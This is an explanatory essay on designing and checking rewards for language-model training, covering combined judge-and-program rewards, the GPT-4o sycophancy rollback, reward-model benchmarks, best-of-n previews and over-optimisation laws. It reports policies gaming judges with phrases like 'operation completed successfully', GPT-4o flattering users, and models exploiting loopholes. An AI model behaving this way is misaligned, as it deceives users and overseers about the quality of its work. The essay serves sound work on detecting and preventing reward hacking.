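*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) combines a judge and a program in one reward. The reward is used to train a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. A judge grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities: format, factuality, consistency, realism and overall quality. The judge score is the average grade multiplied by 5, so it ranges from 5 to 25. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and returns 0 or 25. The judge and the program are combined at a ratio of 9:1. If the judge fails to produce a valid score, the reward is 0.

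Giving both scores the same maximum makes the 9:1 ratio easier to interpret, because a difference in range acts as an extra weight. The ranges still differ, since the judge's lowest valid score is 5 and the program's is 0.

An invalid judgement gets a reward of 0, which is lower than any valid judge score, so the model has no incentive to write text that makes the judge fail. A default such as the average score would create that incentive. But a timeout could lower a good prediction's reward by up to 25 points, so the system should repeat the call before assigning 0, as with unit tests.

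If the 9:1 ratio is a weighted average of two scores for the same response, failing the program's check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, and losing one grade on one of the judge's five qualities lowers it by 0.9. Persuasive wording that raises a wrong prediction by one grade on three qualities therefore more than makes up for failing the check. If the ratio instead describes how many prompts each method scores, the program alone determines the reward on its share of the prompts and has no effect on the rest.

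The policy learned to insert persuasive phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions, which raised the judge's grades without making the predictions more accurate. The Qwen Team credits the program's check with limiting this. To limit it further, the team also shows the judge only the predicted output, not the policy's reasoning, and instructs it to require an exact match wherever the environment's output is predictable.

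Training was stable with the mixture, but two alternatives did not work well. In the first, a judge decided whether the new prediction or one from the initial policy was closer to the real output, and the policy learned slowly. In the second, a judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, and the policy barely improved. That question has no useful answer when the prediction is identical to the real output. These comparisons support detailed grades over a single yes-or-no judgement, but they don't show that 9:1 is a better ratio than, for example, 7:3. Where a program can check a prediction completely, gating the reward on the result would be a stronger safeguard than giving the check a tenth of the total weight.

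### How an added reward weakened another in GPT-4o

Adding a reward can change a model's behaviour even if the designer leaves the existing rewards unchanged. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

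The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI describes this signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs reward therefore probably contributed to the problem, but it hasn't been shown to be the only cause.

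OpenAI didn't publish its reward weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward is 0.4 higher for a candid response than for a flattering one, and the thumbs reward is 0.6 higher for the flattering one. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.5, the candid response's total is still 0.1 higher. If the thumbs reward's weight is raised to 1, the flattering response's total is 0.2 higher.

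Normalisation can weaken the primary reward's effect even when the added reward doesn't conflict with it. If the two rewards are uncorrelated and vary equally, the standard deviation of their sum is √2 times that of the primary reward alone. Dividing by this larger standard deviation reduces the primary reward's contribution to each advantage to about 71% of what it was.

OpenAI missed the problem in its tests before release. Offline evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that the update had added to training, so it was poorly suited to finding faults in them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision and began adding sycophancy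 tests to its release process.

### Keeping objectives apart

Because weights are hard to choose, some researchers ask whether rewards should be combined at all. Liang and colleagues argue against it, first because rewards differ in scale and calibration, which makes weights an unreliable way to control trade-offs. Their second argument is that when rewards conflict, using a single update for all of them produces a compromise policy that does less well on each reward than it could.

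Their method, PRISM, trains a separate policy for each reward and combines the policies when the model writes a response. The exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why this is possible. For two rewards with weights α and 1 − α,

π_ref · exp( (αr₁ + (1 − α)r₂) / β ) = ( π_ref · exp(r₁/β) )^α · ( π_ref · exp(r₂/β) )^(1−α)

The left side is the best policy for the weighted sum, before rescaling. The right side multiplies the best policies for the two separate rewards, each raised to the power of its weight. In theory, mixing policies and mixing rewards therefore give the same result. In practice, mixing policies lets the designer change α after training and may reduce interference between the rewards during training.

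PRISM also trains a negative policy on responses that fail on any of the rewards. To choose each token, the program adds the weighted token scores of the positive policies and subtracts those of the negative one. This only approximates the formula, which applies to whole responses. All the policies share one network and differ in a short learned prefix, but memory and computation still grow with the number of rewards. With two rewards, the program evaluates three versions of the text for every token.

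On two sets of science questions, PRISM's overall score was higher than the best alternative's by 17.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 8.0 points for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size and 0.6 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Much of the 17.8-point gain came from format. On GPQA, the harder set, the DeepSeek model used the correct format in 81% of responses with PRISM and 28% with the best alternative, while its accuracy was 33.0% with PRISM and 30.8% with the alternative. The evidence that separate policies improve the answers themselves is therefore modest.

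An option that requires fewer resources is to turn a secondary reward into a constraint, such as "maximise helpfulness while keeping average safety above 0.95". Training then raises the weight on safety when the average falls below the threshold and lowers it when the average is above it. The designer chooses an acceptable level of safety, which is easier to justify than a fixed weighting of safety against helpfulness. Liang and colleagues warn that such methods are often hard to optimise and unstable in practice.

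Separate policies are hard to justify for a model with one fixed purpose, such as answering arithmetic questions, because someone has to settle on one set of weights anyway. They are easier to justify for a general assistant. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI noted that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and that a single default couldn't capture every preference. Weights that stay adjustable after training could let users choose between brief and detailed answers, though a developer would probably want to keep control of the weight on safety.

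## Checks to run before training starts

Most of these checks use the same few hundred training prompts, with at least 16 responses to each from the model about to be trained. Someone then labels a few hundred of the responses by hand, or with a measure that the designer trusts more than the reward. The early checks take little effort, so it makes sense to fix a reward that fails one of them before continuing. For a learned reward, the prompt-swap tests also belong at the start.

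### Accuracy on the model's own responses

Ranking accuracy is the share of labelled comparisons in which the reward scores the better response higher. For a program that checks answers, the equivalent measures are its false positive and false negative rates.

Public benchmarks report ranking accuracy for many reward models, which a designer can use to choose among them. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how far such a score can be trusted. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and on most of them the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven other tasks. The correlation between the benchmark score and the average result on those tasks was 0.87.

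The benchmark predicted training results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with PPO, using 17 different reward models. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results. Some top-scoring reward models hardly helped because they were built on a different base model than the policy or trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe of a good reward model instead of downloading the model.

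Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly found weak links too:

- Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.
- *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between judges' accuracy on three benchmarks and the quality of the policies they trained. A score that also takes the judges' stated reasons into account reached 0.95 on one of them.
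- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two older benchmarks of the same kind did worse.

A benchmark score therefore helps rule out bad reward models but is a poor way to choose among decent ones. One reason is that benchmarks use responses from models other than the policy being trained. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement. The table gives each reward's accuracy on both kinds of response and the variance of its scores for the policy's responses, after all the rewards were put on the same scale.

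| Reward | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| The true reward | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |
| The true reward with its gaps compressed | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

Someone who looked only at UltraFeedback would choose the third reward model, which is the worst of the three at ranking the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Accuracy should therefore be measured on pairs of the policy's own responses. With 400 labelled pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 60% but not from 67%.

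Accuracy counts every misranking equally, but Shang and colleagues point out that some do no harm. If the reward puts a poor response above a good one but scores the poor one below the policy's average, training still discourages the poor response. Leaving out such errors usually improved accuracy's correlation with training results, though the correlation often remained weak.

### Spread

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. The reward in the last row of the table ranks every pair correctly but gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues proved that low variance in these scores slows training, however accurate the reward is. In their theorem, the minimum time to gain a fixed amount of true reward scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes that minimum ten times longer.

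They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with each reward. The compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For about the first two passes through the data, one learned reward model even worked better than the true reward. In longer runs, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse. After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These figures illustrate the effect but are only a rough measure of it, because they come from a handful of rewards, one of them built to have a low variance.

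To run the check, calculate the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt separately, then average over prompts. The result depends on the reward's scale, so two comparisons make it easier to read:

1. Compare it with the noise. If a judge gives the same response scores that vary by 0.5, and different responses to the same prompt also vary by 0.5, the ranking within a group is mostly chance.
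2. Compare it with differences that should not matter. The "Ties" part of RewardBench 2 asks for things such as a colour of the rainbow, where several answers are equally good. The gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers.

A low spread affects training differently depending on the algorithm. Razin and colleagues mainly used one that subtracts a baseline without dividing by the group's standard deviation, so small gaps between rewards led to small updates. Dividing by the standard deviation would instead amplify the noise. The spread has to be measured again for every new starting model, because Razin and colleagues show that a reward can separate one model's responses well and give nearly equal scores to another's.

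### Groups with both right and wrong answers

For a reward of 0 or 1, the spread depends only on how often the model succeeds. The chance that a group of G responses contains both right and wrong answers, and so gives a signal, is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

where p is the success rate on the prompt.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
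| 5% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% | 81% |

The calculation has to be done prompt by prompt. If the model always answers half of the prompts correctly and never answers the other half, its average success rate is 50%, but no group gives a signal.

Estimating p from a few samples also causes errors. A prompt with no correct answer in 16 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 17%. When exactly one of the 16 is correct, putting p = 1/16 into the formula gives a 40% share of mixed groups, although half of all groups of eight drawn from those responses would contain the correct one. Counting mixed groups directly avoids this bias.

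If most groups give no signal, the designer can choose different prompts or sample larger groups. Partial credit is another option, but Shang and colleagues found that it can work worse than rewarding only full success. They gave a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, a reward of 0.5 per constraint could teach it only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that met both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally hard at the start, either reward tended to work well.

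In their theory, this happens because a response with a middling reward gains probability as long as it scores above the policy's average. If it is also far more common than the best response, the policy can settle on it for a very long time. This check is therefore more useful if it also lists the kinds of response that earn a middling reward and counts how often the model writes each one.

### Trivial responses

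The next check, which takes minutes, is to write a few responses that involve no effort, score each one on about 100 prompts, and compare the scores with those of the model's ordinary responses. For arithmetic, the no-effort responses might look like this:

| Response to "What is 17 × 24?" | Correct outcome | Likely fault if it scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | No credit | The program treats a missing answer as a default value |
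| "I can't help with that." | No credit | A judge or reward model favours refusals |
| "17 × 24" as the final answer | No credit | The program evaluates expressions |
| "408, 418 or 428" | No credit | The program searches for any match |
| "408" followed by 500 words of filler | No more than "408" alone | The reward favours length |
| "This answer is correct and complete." | No credit | A judge accepts claims about the response |

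None of these should outscore an honest attempt, except that "I don't know" should score higher than a wrong answer if the designer has decided to reward abstention.

A learned reward or a judge may score a trivial response high on some prompts and low on others, so the most useful number is the share of prompts on which the trivial response scores above the median of the model's own responses. Refusals deserve particular attention because a refusal can be the best answer to one prompt and useless for another. *RewardBench* (2024) examined how strongly various reward models favour refusals.

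Mistakenly giving a high score to a response the model almost never writes may do little harm in a short run, because a response that starts out rare contributes little to each update. Shang and colleagues proved this for a simplified policy, but their bound weakens as training gets longer, and a short or empty response may not be rare. Fixing the score before training is easier than estimating how long training can run before the fault shows up.

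This check only finds faults that the designer has thought of.

### Best-of-n as a preview

Best-of-n selection can uncover faults in the reward that nobody anticipated. The check is to grade the selected response for each prompt with the more trusted measure. As n rises, the selected responses show what a policy would produce if it put more weight on this reward.

A single pool of K responses can be used for every n up to K. If the responses are sorted from lowest to highest reward, the one in position j is the best of n random draws with probability C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the trusted scores with these weights gives a much smoother curve than drawing samples again for each n.

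The usual measure of how far selection has moved from the starting model is

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. This gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely responses and one of them is right, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n becomes.

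Best-of-n is less informative when the reward is a yes-or-no check, because once one response in the pool passes, more samples bring no improvement. Suppose the model is right 10% of the time, and the check accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The check then accepts 14% of all responses, and 68% of those are right, so the accuracy of best-of-n levels off at 68%. Reading a sample of accepted responses would give the same information.

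A warning sign for a graded reward is that it keeps rising while the trusted score levels off or falls. A second judge may make the same mistakes as the reward, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that judges also tend to favour their own text and text from related models. Answer keys, unit tests and human readers are safer where available.

### What over-optimisation curves look like

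The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they replaced human annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimized a policy against each small reward model and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold reward.

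The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the damage from over-optimisation. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The best-of-n curve, fitted on n up to 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of d² = 6.25 and an n of about 1,400. At n = 16, the gold reward is at 79% of its peak and still rising, so the curve up to that point doesn't show the later decline.

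Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so a KL value from a best-of-n preview isn't a safe limit for training. The two methods looked more alike at the same training reward. In their setup, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not raise the gold reward reached at a given divergence, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

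*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explained the initial rise and added the amount of preference data. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

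σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Since p is unknown in practice, the formula doesn't tell a designer what K to use, but it does show how K should grow. Ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats.

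In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and n up to 8,192, the peak reward followed this law closely. A plain logarithm of M fitted almost as well. For the smallest reward model, its R² was 0.990, against 0.992 for the law. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies, and their annotator was a model too.

Accuracy does not always fall as n, the number of responses the reward model chooses from, increases. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 reward models on five tasks with known answers, using 32 responses per prompt. Only one of the 65 combinations of model and task showed a clear peak followed by a fall, with accuracy peaking at n = 2 and dropping 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three more got worse as soon as n exceeded 1. All four combinations involved the same set of Python problems.

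Gui and colleagues attribute the shape of the curve to the reward's largest errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution and don't depend on quality, raising n keeps helping. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the highest scores reflect error more than quality as n grows, and the selected responses drift back to average quality. If the errors are largest for bad responses, selecting by reward can do worse than picking at random.

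A preview therefore provides no evidence about values of n larger than its pool. A flaw that affects one response in 10,000 has a 0.3% chance of turning up among 32 samples, but a training run may generate millions of responses. If the curve turns down, the designer should fix the reward. A rising curve is weaker evidence, because it only covers responses that the starting model writes fairly often.

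### Small runs to predict when hacking takes over

When a designer knows about a loophole and can detect its use but can't close it, a few small training runs are more informative than how often the model uses the loophole before training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the loophole. A model that used the loophole more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point.

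A simple simulator fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%. An estimate from five real runs of the larger model had an error of 23.5%. The simulator needs a reliable detector and the same pool of prompts.

Deng and colleagues also found that hacking began earlier when they sampled more responses per prompt or ordered prompts from easy to hard. Both methods are common remedies for groups without a signal, so a designer who uses either should watch for hacking earlier in the run.

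### A complete specification for the arithmetic task

The following specification is for a model that answers multiplication questions such as 17 × 24.

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A system instruction and one question. The instruction asks for one whole number in digits, or "I don't know", between answer tags |
| Unit | One reward for the whole response |
| Correct | 1 |
| Correct in at most 200 tokens | 1.2 |
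| "I don't know" between the tags | 0 |
| Wrong, unparseable, or cut off at 1,000 tokens | −1/3 |
| Normalisation | Groups of eight; subtract the group's mean, do not divide by its standard deviation |
| KL penalty | β = 0.05, inside the reward, using the K1 estimator; logged separately from r |

With a penalty of 1/3, answering is worthwhile when the model has more than a 25% chance of being right, or about 22% if a correct answer would also earn the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation would change these thresholds.

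The KL penalty is meant to keep the model's working readable. At β = 0.05, a KL divergence of 4 nats lowers the reward by 0.2, the same amount as the length bonus.

The length bonus can reduce accuracy, even though only correct answers earn it. A short method earns more on average than a long one if its accuracy is at least 87% of the long one's, so training could lower accuracy by as much as 13 percentage points in exchange for shorter responses. The limit of 200 tokens is meant to leave room for careful working, so that this trade-off rarely arises. The designer should check the lengths of the starting model's correct responses and raise the limit if many of them exceed it.

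Here are the scores for five sample responses, with the advantages they would have as a group of five, before the KL penalty.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 340 + 68, final answer 408, 60 tokens | 1.2 | +0.89 |
| Final answer 408 after 450 tokens of checking | 1 | +0.69 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.31 |
| 340 + 78, final answer 418, 70 tokens | −1/3 | −0.64 |
| Reaches 408 in its working, then rambles until the limit | −1/3 | −0.64 |

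The last response shows why the program must check for the end-of-text token before it looks for an answer. The length limit should go up if more than a few per cent of the starting model's responses reach it.

In this design, the reward for abstaining falls between the rewards for a correct answer and a wrong one. Leaving the bonus aside, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones by more than three to one. Suppose the model answers a hard question correctly 2% of the time, abstains 40% of the time and otherwise answers wrongly. The average reward is then −0.17. In the toy policy with one adjustable score per response, a step raises the score for abstaining by 0.4 × 0.17 ≈ 0.07 and the score for the correct answer by only 0.02 × 1.17 ≈ 0.02. Training should therefore start with questions on which the model gives at least one correct answer for every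 three wrong ones, and add harder questions as the model improves.

The designer should also decide in advance what would stop the run, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. The exact thresholds below are matters of judgement. Any of these observations should stop the run:

- Accuracy on held-out questions, measured with a separately written program, falls at two evaluations in a row while the training reward rises.
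- The model abstains on more than 5% of its responses to questions that it usually answered correctly before training.
- More than 5% of responses share a trick that earns reward without a sound answer. Waiting until half of them do, as in the definition of onset in *SimHack*, would be too late.
- The share of responses that reach the length limit doubles.
- The KL divergence keeps climbing for 100 steps with no gain in held-out accuracy.
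- Fewer than one group in ten contains both a correct answer and another kind of response. The model has then either learned the task or stopped trying, and its held-out accuracy will show which.
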